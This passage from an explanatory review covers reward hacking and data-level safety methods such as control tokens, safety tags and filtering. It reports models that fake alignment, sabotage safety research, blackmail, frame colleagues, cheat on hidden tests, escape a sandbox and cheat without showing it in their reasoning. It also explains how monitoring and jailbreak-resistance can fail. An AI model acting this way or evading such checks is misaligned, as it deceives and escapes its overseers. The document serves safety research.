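The automatic tests used to reward coding models also have gaps. A model can sometimes make the tests pass, or hard-code the expected outputs, without writing a program that solves the problem.

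In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe the original in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents it trained on beforehand, and then ran RL on coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to code. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that it pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. The most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried was inoculation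 prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable.

If the result is general, a fault in a test suite could lead a model to deceive its users as well as write bad code. The two replications only partly agree on how general it is.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about the exploits. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it did so almost every time by the end of the run. As hacking rose sharply, so did misbehaviour on three evaluations. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, a trading assistant could invent a legal violation by a human colleague to gain influence. Misbehaviour did not rise in this way in runs where the model never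 learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the exploits, even though the prompt also told them not to use those exploits. Their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four prompted runs that the team identified as the worst, the average misalignment rate across evaluations was between 4% and 6.4%, and most of the misalignment came from one or two evaluations. One Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials after training on synthetic documents. In another setting, which combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became significantly less misaligned.

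The AISI team also found that the original graders had often marked garbled or evasive replies from small models as misaligned, and replaced them with a stricter one. They suspect that models can memorise a few exploits without learning anything more general. That may be part of the explanation, but Jose and Stastny also used only a few exploits and saw a clear effect. The team also suggests that the models may differ in how strongly they associate cheating with being bad.

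*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay by an Anthropic researcher, counts reward hacking among the easier alignment problems because developers can detect it and train it away. The researcher also considers the misaligned models seen so far the easy kind, because they state their bad intentions openly in their reasoning, but expects more capable models to hide such intentions better.

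### Cheating when the answer is not a reward

Reward hacking now affects evaluation as well as training. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks the model extracted information about hidden tests, and in one it found source code that revealed the expected answer.

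| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty, and METR regards none of them as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Its evaluation doesn't show that RL caused the behaviour, though a model rewarded for beating faulty tests would be expected to try to beat new ones.

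In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking as "a common problem in training and evaluations".

### Stronger penalties and several judges

Gao and colleagues found that the obvious repair, a stronger KL penalty (a higher $\beta$), had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. At the same KL distance from the initial model, penalised and unpenalised runs had the same gold score, but the penalised run had a higher proxy score, so its reward was even more misleading. They warned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

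The roof example shows why a penalty can't do much more than this. The misleading reply is four times as likely as the candid one at every value of $\beta$, because the two have the same score and the KL term contains no information about which is true. Raising $\beta$ limits both the damage and the improvement. To choose $\beta$ well, the developer needs an independent measure of quality, or at least a rule such as the limit of about $\log(pM)$ from Aouad and colleagues.

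A penalty may also change how a model hacks. Golechha and colleagues compared runs without the penalty ($\beta = 0$) and with it ($\beta = 0.02$). Both learned to hack, but with the penalty the model more often wrote out an apparently honest attempt at the problem and then cheated anyway. Its measured misalignment was lower, which might be a real improvement or might mean that the misbehaviour had become harder to see. The comparison covered only two models, with too few repeated runs to be confident of the result.

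Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score the misleading reply at 1, 0.9 and 0.2, it gets 0.2, so an answer earns a high reward only if every model scores it highly. This works only when the models make different mistakes. If the same contractors labelled all the data and none of them noticed the omission, all three models may well give the reply the top score.

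Most of the evidence for ensembles predates 2025. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), that found ensembles useful against overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Better graders and sounder environments

A developer can also reduce the number of exploitable errors in the reward model by making it larger or training it on more comparisons, though the extra data helps only slightly. Repeating the cycle with fresh comparisons may help more, because people then label the answers that the reward model overrated.

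Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit. If the developer divides the same total distance into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model before each, the RL formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

The peak then lies $k$ times as far out and is $k$ times as high. This is implausible for large $k$, and the researchers say it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. They derived it by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, and did not test it. Even in the formula, new rounds don't recover the part of the score lost to ordinary noise.

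The equivalent for automatic checks is to repair the tests. Jose and Stastny trained some models on a version of their environment with every known exploit removed. Those models did not learn to hack and were less misaligned than the ones that did. This is probably the cleanest repair, since a model can't earn a reward from an exploit that has been removed. But they had put the flaws there themselves. A developer with a large collection of real environments would have to find the flaws, and the model being trained may find them first.

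Some researchers instead try to train models out of reward hacking. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed and tested training methods for ten faults, including exploiting a proxy for the user's goal. They tested the methods for that fault on a model with 2 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would therefore score zero, rather than the 45% an ordinary average would give.

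For all ten faults, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so overoptimisation also occurred in the research project itself. Chen and colleagues trained each method for only about half an hour on one processor, and it is unclear whether the improvement would last through a long RL run that keeps rewarding exploits.

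### Monitoring, and what the grader may read

Monitoring can help contain reward hacking by detecting it. A monitor is a person or program that checks a model's actions for misbehaviour, often with access to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor, and that RL at the scale of current frontier models did not appear to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A developer can sometimes match a large model's ability by running a smaller one with more reasoning, which gives the monitor more to check but takes more computing power.

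A monitor stays independent of training if the developer responds to its alarms by fixing the environment. But if each alarm lowers the reward, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and training will favour whatever the monitor misses. This is the argument for not showing the grader the chain of thought. A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan, and the second may be the smaller change.

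METR is somewhat reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI has a policy of not training against the chain of thought and monitors internal use extensively. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably also have caught something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

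Developers can break this policy by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that it had accidentally let language-model graders read the chain of thought during some of the RL training for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

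Hiding the reasoning from the grader also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Golechha and colleagues rewarded their models for passing the tests and for putting their reasoning between the right markers, but never for what the reasoning said. Some of the models still wrote reasoning that did not match what they then did. One reader who tried a released version of these models reported that it cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts with its reasoning removed, so in that case the cheating did not depend on the chain of thought that a monitor would read.

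## The case for tagging behaviour in the training data

Reward hacking arises when a model trains on its own scored outputs. Conditional training, the tagging method introduced earlier, instead uses its classifier only on existing text, before training begins.

### Control codes and decision transformers

Researchers were steering text generation with explicit attributes by 2017, according to Castillo and colleagues. The first large example they describe is CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019. Its control codes recorded where a text came from, such as its web address or its section of Reddit, so nobody had to judge the text to label it.

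A similar idea appeared in reinforcement learning in 2019, in the paper *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down: Don't Predict Rewards – Just Map Them to Actions*. The decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, works this way. It trains on records of an agent's situations, actions and rewards, and learns to predict the action from the other two. When a researcher enters a high reward, the model outputs the kind of action that went with high rewards in the records. Korbak and colleagues describe their method as the same approach applied to text, with a sentence in place of the action and a control token in place of the reward.

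### The algorithm

The developer scores each segment of a document (a sentence of prose or a line of code) with a classifier, then puts a good token before each segment that passes a threshold and a bad token before each one that fails. The developer trains the model on the tagged text in the ordinary way, then generates text by starting with the good token.

If $x^i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ segments and $c^i$ is its control token, training maximises

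$$\log P_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P_\theta(c^i\mid h^i)+\log P_\theta(x^i\mid h^i,c^i)\Big]$$

where $h^i$ stands for all the segments and tokens before the $i$-th. The second term teaches the model to write a segment that fits its label. The first teaches it to predict the label before it has seen the segment, which makes the model a forecaster of its own behaviour. That by-product becomes important in the proposals below.

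Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment of a document worked substantially better than putting one control token at the start, as earlier work had usually done. They also left a random 1% of sentences without a token. This slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text, which has no control tokens, and barely worsened its behaviour.

The model can also generate control tokens itself, since it trained on them. Without restrictions, it might finish a good sentence, then generate the bad token and write a bad sentence. For prose, the researchers set the probability of both tokens to zero after the initial control token, so that one token has to influence everything that follows. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model generate the good token before each new line, and deleted these tokens afterwards.

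### What the good token selects

Suppose the model learns the labelled text perfectly. The probability of a segment $x$ after a good token is then, by Bayes' rule,

$$P(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

with everything also depending on the preceding text. The classifier gives each segment one label, so $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is either 1 or 0. Segments labelled bad disappear, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. This is the absolute ban that Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe as an alternative to the KL-penalised target, and here ordinary prediction aims at it directly.

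The estate agent's chatbot shows how tagging differs from optimising a reward. Before any intervention, 60% of the time it falsely told the buyers that the roof was sound, 35% of the time it suggested a surveyor, and 5% of the time it admitted the leak. If the classifier marks only the lie as bad, conditioning on the good token removes the lie and keeps the other two answers in their original 7:1 ratio, so the chatbot suggests a surveyor 87.5% of the time and admits the leak 12.5% of the time. After RL with a small KL penalty, it admitted the leak 95% of the time.

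A stricter threshold makes the good token more selective. If the surveyor answer also counts as bad, the candid answer is the only one left and gets 100%. But the model then has to learn what good text looks like from a twentieth of the examples. Korbak and colleagues gave a sentence the good token only if the classifier scored its probability of being toxic below 0.056%. Only about 5% of sentences met that threshold, so the bad token covered a great deal of ordinary text as well as abuse.

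### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. For the toxicity and personal data tasks, the models trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text. For the coding style task, the models trained on 1.5 million Python files from GitHub and had to follow PEP 8, the standard Python style guide.

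For each behaviour, the researchers compared plain next-token training with five other objectives. Four were described earlier: deletion, conditional training, unlikelihood training and reward-weighted regression. The fifth, advantage-weighted regression, subtracts the model's running estimate of the reward before weighting a segment, so a segment gains weight only if it is better than expected at that point in the document.

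The researchers measured behaviour by drawing 4,096 short samples from each model without a prompt and averaging the classifier's scores. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the plainly trained model and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, for the model with conditional training. The scores of the worst samples fell by a similar factor. For both conditional training and deletion, the score was still falling when training ended, so a longer run might have lowered it further.

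They first measured general ability by the KL divergence from GPT-3, which shows how well the small model predicts text that GPT-3 wrote. This measure favours plain training, because GPT-3 was a plain next-token predictor. Conditional training offered the best compromise between behaviour and ability. On all three tasks, any other feedback method that beat it on one measure did worse on the other, and this was true of no other method. Deletion, for example, scored better on coding style but had a higher KL divergence.

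Conditional training also did well on language tests. It slightly beat plain training on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, to see how much useful knowledge each had picked up in pretraining.

| Training objective | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-data models |
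|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token prediction | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Deletion | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with random weights scored 53.4, so the weakest method for toxicity had lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training caused no measurable loss, since its averages differ from those of plain training by less than the variation between repeated runs. Supporters take this as evidence that a model can learn from bad text without imitating it. The table shows a clearer advantage for conditional training over the weighting methods than over deletion, which scored within about a point of it on both sets of models.

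Code was the exception. On HumanEval, where models write short programs that are run against tests, all five methods did worse than plain training, and the gap was wider than on the language tests. Deletion caught up with plain training when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Conditional training did not, and deletion and both weighting methods matched or beat it. Tagging for style may therefore have made these models worse at writing programs that work.

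### The same classifier on both sides

The same programs labelled the training data and scored the samples. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore shows that the model learned to avoid text that its classifier flags. This amounts to avoiding toxic text only to the extent that the classifier is right.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 1,000 samples from a plain model contain ten open insults and ten sarcastic ones, and the classifier detects only the open ones. Sarcastic insults in the training data would then be given the good token. If conditional training reduces the open insults from ten to one and doesn't affect the sarcastic ones, the measured number of insults falls tenfold, while the true number falls from 20 to 11.

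False positives can also make the result look better than it is. The detector for personal data looked for email addresses, social security numbers, and the names of people, places and organisations. A single detection gave a sentence the bad token, so "Paris is the capital of France" would count as a leak. A model can score well on such a test partly by mentioning fewer names.

The researchers also chose thresholds and similar settings using the resulting models' misalignment scores and KL divergences, the same measures they then reported. Plain training has no such settings, so this gives all five methods a small advantage over it. A thirteenfold improvement still does not look like an accident, but how large it would seem to a human reader is unknown, because nobody in the study read the samples and judged them independently.

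### Ten rounds of attack

Samples without a prompt are an easy test, since nobody is trying to provoke the model. Korbak and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT to search for prompts that would make each model misbehave. They started with a pool of prompts known or designed to cause misbehaviour. In each round they measured how badly the target model responded to each prompt, picked four, favouring the most effective, and showed these to InstructGPT as examples. InstructGPT wrote 20 more, which went into the pool. They ran ten rounds, and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and behaviour.

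The researchers put the control token before the hostile prompt and blocked the bad token in the response. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's average response after ten rounds was up to ten times better than the plain model's. But the responses of every model trained with feedback kept getting worse, with no clear plateau after ten rounds, so an attacker who continued for longer would presumably have drawn out worse responses. The researchers say that these models are not safe in every setting.

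Results for the most effective prompts listed are less even than the averages. The worst insult drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the plain model. The highest average for any listed prompt was 0.16 with the conditionally trained model and only 0.008 with the unlikelihood model. For personal data, the conditionally trained model did worse than the plain model. The plain model's most effective prompt produced 0.036 detected items per character, while the conditionally trained model's produced 0.058, or about one every 17 characters. That prompt was a list of five email addresses, which the model presumably continued. Conditional training therefore lowered the average risk across the pool of prompts, but at least one prompt could still override the token.

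### A tag for each behaviour

One good token and one bad token can only label text as good or bad overall. Roger Dearnaley's 2023 essay *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposes a more detailed version. He would train separate classifiers for deceit, power-seeking, criminality, anger and other behaviours, and mark the start and end of each passage that shows one of them. Each mark would be a single token, so that the developer could control it directly.

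The developer could then choose different rules for each use, and could change them in the middle of a reply. The developer might ban the anger tag in a customer-service assistant, however rude the customer is, but allow it freely in a model writing a novel. The developer could also lower a tag's probability without setting it to zero, so that the behaviour appears only when the context makes it very likely. These controls take a few tokens and no further training. Dearnaley expects the method to appeal to companies that have little interest in safety, because they can sell precise control over a model's tone and content as a feature.

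His proposal also lets developers use the model's predictions as a warning. The software can record the probability the model assigns to the deceit tag before blocking it. A sudden rise would suggest that the model is about to lie, or that someone is using a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. This method needs no second network and gives the warning before the behaviour occurs, whereas a separate output classifier needs some output to classify first.

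Blocking a tag can remove most of a behaviour, but more of it remains in contexts where the behaviour is common. Suppose that in some context half of the continuations in the training text are lies, and that the classifier caught nine lies in ten with no false alarms. A perfectly trained model gives the deceit tag a probability of 45%. Once the software blocks the tag, the remaining 55% consists of 50 points of honest text and 5 points of lies that the classifier missed, so about 9% of the replies are still lies. In a context where only 2% of continuations are lies, the tag gets 1.8%, and about 0.2% of the replies are lies after blocking. The tag's probability is highest where blocking leaves the most lies, which is a good reason to monitor that probability as well as block the tag.

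This arithmetic also shows that Dearnaley overstates his case when he writes that a model without access to bad tags will never simulate a badly behaved speaker. Blocking a tag stops only behaviour the model would have tagged. The red-teaming results are a reason for the same caution, because Korbak's conditionally trained models could not produce the bad token either.

Dearnaley admits that labelling everything would be expensive. He suggests using GPT-4 to build the classifiers and then training cheaper models to copy its decisions, or running a cheap filter first and sending only the suspicious passages to a better judge. He estimates that even labelling a whole corpus with GPT-4 would cost less than training a successor on it. Korbak and colleagues add that developers pay for labels only once, because they can reuse them for other models. RLHF can't spread its costs this way, since each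 new model produces new answers to score.

### The difficulties he lists

Dearnaley thinks the idea might work up to roughly human-level AI, but he does not present it as a full solution to alignment, and he ends the essay with a list of problems.

- The tags cover bad behaviour that humans have shown in writing, or that the model can recognise as similar. A system much cleverer than people might invent something else.
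- Somebody has to list the behaviours and do separate work on each one, which assumes that misbehaviour divides into a manageable number of kinds.
- Classifiers are hard to protect against carefully chosen examples, and the trained model is now acting as a classifier of its own text. He therefore expects skilled jailbreakers to get through.
- A tag is either present or absent, whereas anger comes in degrees. Tags for different intensities would help.
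- Changing the tags means pretraining again. He suggests testing each change by fine-tuning, then including it the next time the developer retrains the model to update its knowledge.

Readers of the essay raised two more problems. One reader objected that a model which cannot produce bad text could not explain why something is bad or warn a user about it. Dearnaley replied that the classifier should tag lies but not accusations of lying, so that the model could still report a deception with the deceit tag blocked. The classifier would then have the difficult task of distinguishing doing something from discussing it.

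Several readers also worried that a switch for good behaviour could be used to produce bad behaviour, and that a software error or a leak of the model's weights could give the wrong people control of it. Dearnaley agreed that it would be unwise to publish a model with a working criminality tag. He suggested training a second model to copy the first with that tag permanently off, and accepted that the copy would be bad at writing crime fiction. He also said that safety researchers working in a secure setting could use the switch to produce misbehaviour on demand and test their defences against it.

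### A tag scattered through unsafe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a related method to models with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in the 2023 comparison. They used a single tag to mark potentially unsafe content and left safe text untagged. Two classifiers scored the data from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score because they preferred false alarms to misses. They then inserted the tag at random positions in each unsafe segment, at a rate of 5% of the segment's length, so a 200-token passage would get about ten tags.

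Scattering the tag changes what its probability means. In Korbak's scheme the model predicts a label only where a segment begins. Here the tag could come next at any point in an unsafe passage, so a well-trained model's prediction is roughly

$$P(\text{tag next})\approx 0.05\times P(\text{this passage is unsafe})$$

After every word, the developer can measure the probability that the model assigns to the tag. This probability normally peaks at about 5%, so a reading of 2% would mean that the model estimates a roughly 40% chance that the passage is unsafe. Even a low probability can therefore be a strong warning.

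Maini and colleagues also tried inserting tags at 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils). More tags give the model more practice at predicting them, but also interrupt the text more often. The team also included some tagged examples in the fine-tuning data so that the model would retain the association.

### Safe Beam Search

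To use the tag at run time, Maini and colleagues changed how the model chooses its words. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies. At each step it extends each one with various possible next tokens and keeps the extended replies with the highest overall probability. Safe Beam Search also computes the probability that the tag would come next after each extended reply. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable replies from the other half.

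To illustrate one step, we can imagine that the developer of the estate agent's chatbot trained it in this way with a tag for deceit. The search keeps two beams and tries three next words for each. The beams so far are "The roof", with a probability of 0.6, and "You should", with 0.3. The model extends them as follows.

| Extended reply | Probability of the reply so far | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
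|---|---|---|---|
| The roof is | 0.42 | 3.0% | thrown out |
| The roof has | 0.09 | 1.5% | thrown out |
| The roof leaked | 0.06 | 0.1% | kept |
| You should ask | 0.15 | 0.4% | kept |
| You should not | 0.06 | 0.6% | thrown out |
| You should know | 0.03 | 0.2% | passes the filter, but is less probable |

The two remaining replies are "You should ask" and "The roof leaked". Ordinary beam search would have kept "The roof is", which was by far the most probable reply and would probably have continued as "The roof is sound".

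The search also discarded "The roof is leaking", which would have been an honest answer. Because the filter is relative, it always discards half of the candidates and keeps the other half, even when all of them are harmless or all of them are dangerous. A fixed limit on the tag's probability would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to find the right value. Looking ahead also takes extra computing power, because the model has to process every candidate before choosing among them.

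Maini and colleagues tested models after fine-tuning them on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. A model pretrained on unaltered web text fulfilled 38.8% of harmful requests. Changes to the training text, including rewritten passages and examples of refusal, lowered this to 20.0%, and adding tags to the pretraining data lowered it to about 8%. The evaluation measured responses to requests from public test sets, which is less circular than scoring samples with the classifier that labelled the training data. The researchers always combined tagging with the altered text, so their results don't show how well tagging would work on ordinary web data.

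### Larger models and commercial use

At least one large developer seems to have tried the method early. Rallio (2023), writing for the open-source group LAION in May of that year, states in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* that Google used conditional pretraining to create PaLM 2, and refers readers to the passages on control tokens in Google's technical report. Rallio doesn't say what the tokens marked or how much they helped, so the post is weak evidence that a commercial developer found them useful.

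Rallio released LAION's own models, with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters, trained on documents that begin with a readable list of tags and a short synopsis. The group made them by continuing to train existing models on up to about two million tagged examples. In a demonstration, changing the tags made the same model act as a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot. The group published no measurements alongside this demonstration. Rallio's main argument is that anyone can read a list of tags and dispute it, whereas most companies keep their reward models and instructions private.

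*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about size, from models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used CTRL's kind of label, putting each document's web domain before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well across ten tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. This counts against the worry that labels must make a model less capable, although the researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment.

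They also repeated the toxicity test from 2023, with the same classifier and the same number of samples. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely than starting without an address. It helped an ordinary model too, but less. Wikipedia's address also changes the subject and style of the text, so the result is only weak evidence that a label could remove the insults from, say, a heated forum discussion and leave the discussion intact.

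Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained the model to predict the document but not its address, because predicting both slightly hurt its test results. This drops the first term from the formula for conditional training. The label still steers the model, but the model never learns to predict the label, so it can't provide the warning that Dearnaley's plan calls for. A developer who wants both steering and warning may have to accept a slightly less capable model.

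They also found that a model trained only on labelled documents did badly when the label was missing. On one set of science questions it scored 28.8%, against 42.7% for ordinary training. To remedy this, they removed the labels for the last 10% of training. Korbak's untagged 1% of sentences served a similar purpose, and a developer using tags in a general-purpose model would probably need a similar measure.

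More recent work tries to make the tags easier to change. Castillo and colleagues give their 3-billion-parameter model a separate input for labels. They start from hundreds of automatically discovered features, because a developer who picks a few tags by hand must train again to add another. *MOSAIC* (2026) avoids pretraining by leaving an existing model's weights unchanged and learning fewer than ten artificial tokens for each category of harm, which the developer adds to the input to apply that restriction. These tokens are easy to add, but they can interfere with one another, and the number of combinations doubles with every new category. Ten categories allow 1,024 combinations, so testing them all soon becomes impractical, and Dearnaley's list of tags would face the same problem.

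## The case for removing, rewriting or adding training text

Tags work only if whoever runs the model sets up the software to supply or block them, and anyone who downloads the weights can skip that step. Some developers therefore prefer to change the training text itself, so that the model behaves well without special tokens. They can delete text, rewrite it, or add more of the kind they want the model to learn from.

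### Removing hazardous knowledge

The best evidence for deleting training text comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to release open models that would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse requests for such help, but anyone with the weights can undo that training, often with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. If the model never learned the biology, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

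Their filter has two stages. First, a simple program searched the training corpus for key terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier then selected which of the rest to delete. Because it ran only on those documents, it used less than 1% of the computing that training took. For the strictest model, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the search had flagged. This was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and must have included a lot of harmless biology.

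The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is safe to publish. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

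The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models with the best post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data than running more steps.

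Models trained on filtered text can still use information in a prompt, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this, but no defence tested worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Adding false biology, written by Claude, to the training text often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because it taught them enough of the vocabulary to guess.

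### Why behaviour is harder to delete

Facts about a virus appear in a small number of documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily work the facts out. Lying, however, needs no special knowledge. An estate agent's chatbot can deceive buyers by writing "The roof is sound" when it isn't, and it could have learned that sentence from thousands of honest advertisements. Deleting every lie from the corpus would leave those advertisements in place, as well as the information that buyers want a sound roof.

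Maini and colleagues found that deletion could even make behaviour worse. A model trained only on web text with a harm score of 0, the safest of their six grades, fulfilled 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unaltered web text. They attribute this to the model never having seen harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. However, five points is a small difference to base a general rule on, and the safest text also differs from the rest of the web in subject and style.

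*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It compares models given rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal from various points in pretraining with a model trained only on safe text. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The two studies share several researchers and much of their data, so this support is not fully independent. The result also shows that safe text alone is worse than safe text with good examples added, not that it is worse than the raw web.

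O'Brien and colleagues suspect that both results are right. They think a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour in order to avoid it, but that this applies only to tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes, and not to precise facts. The filtered models they tested from Maini's project did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. The distinction is still a hypothesis, and some behaviours, such as writing malware, need both knowledge and willingness.

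### Does bad text make correction easier?

Earlier evidence suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text on purpose. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then applied several common corrections to each model, including steering. Steering finds the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activations away from it while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from the Toxigen test, where lower is better.

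| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan text to the training corpus made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it also made every correction method work better. The improvement was slight for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO and steering, though for steering it shrank once 4chan text exceeded about a tenth of the corpus.

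The researchers explain this through what they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction for concept $i$, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is its overlap with whichever other concept it resembles most. Suppose the directions for toxicity and politics have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the politics direction, and it may write worse about politics. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, giving the model more examples of a rare pattern reduced that pattern's entanglement. The researchers did not measure entanglement in the larger models, but they did find that simple classifiers could pick out toxicity more accurately from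 the activations of a model trained with 4chan text.

Strong steering damaged the model's general predictions, more so in the model trained with 4chan text. Weak steering did very little damage. Li, Chen and colleagues also compared their method with two earlier ones that, similar to tagging, label each training sentence's toxicity in ordinary words. The labelled models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen. The 4chan model with weak steering did better than both, on Toxigen and on a second set of prompts. But steering, like tags, needs special software at run time. DPO doesn't, and with it the 4chan model did worse than the labelled models on Toxigen but much better on the second set.

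### Rewriting the bad text

Rewriting a harmful document can keep its information without training the model to imitate its tone. Maini and colleagues treated documents differently depending on their harmfulness scores. An 8-billion-parameter language model rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 in one of a dozen formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and added an explanation of why the material was sensitive. In one example, a web page displaying a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the photograph to a child. The project produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

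The researchers turned the worst documents, those with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations to make the conversations more varied and realistic. They then turned each conversation into an article about the ethics of the request, and they call these articles moral education.

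Each row in the next table adds one ingredient to the row above it, starting from the model with only the safest text.

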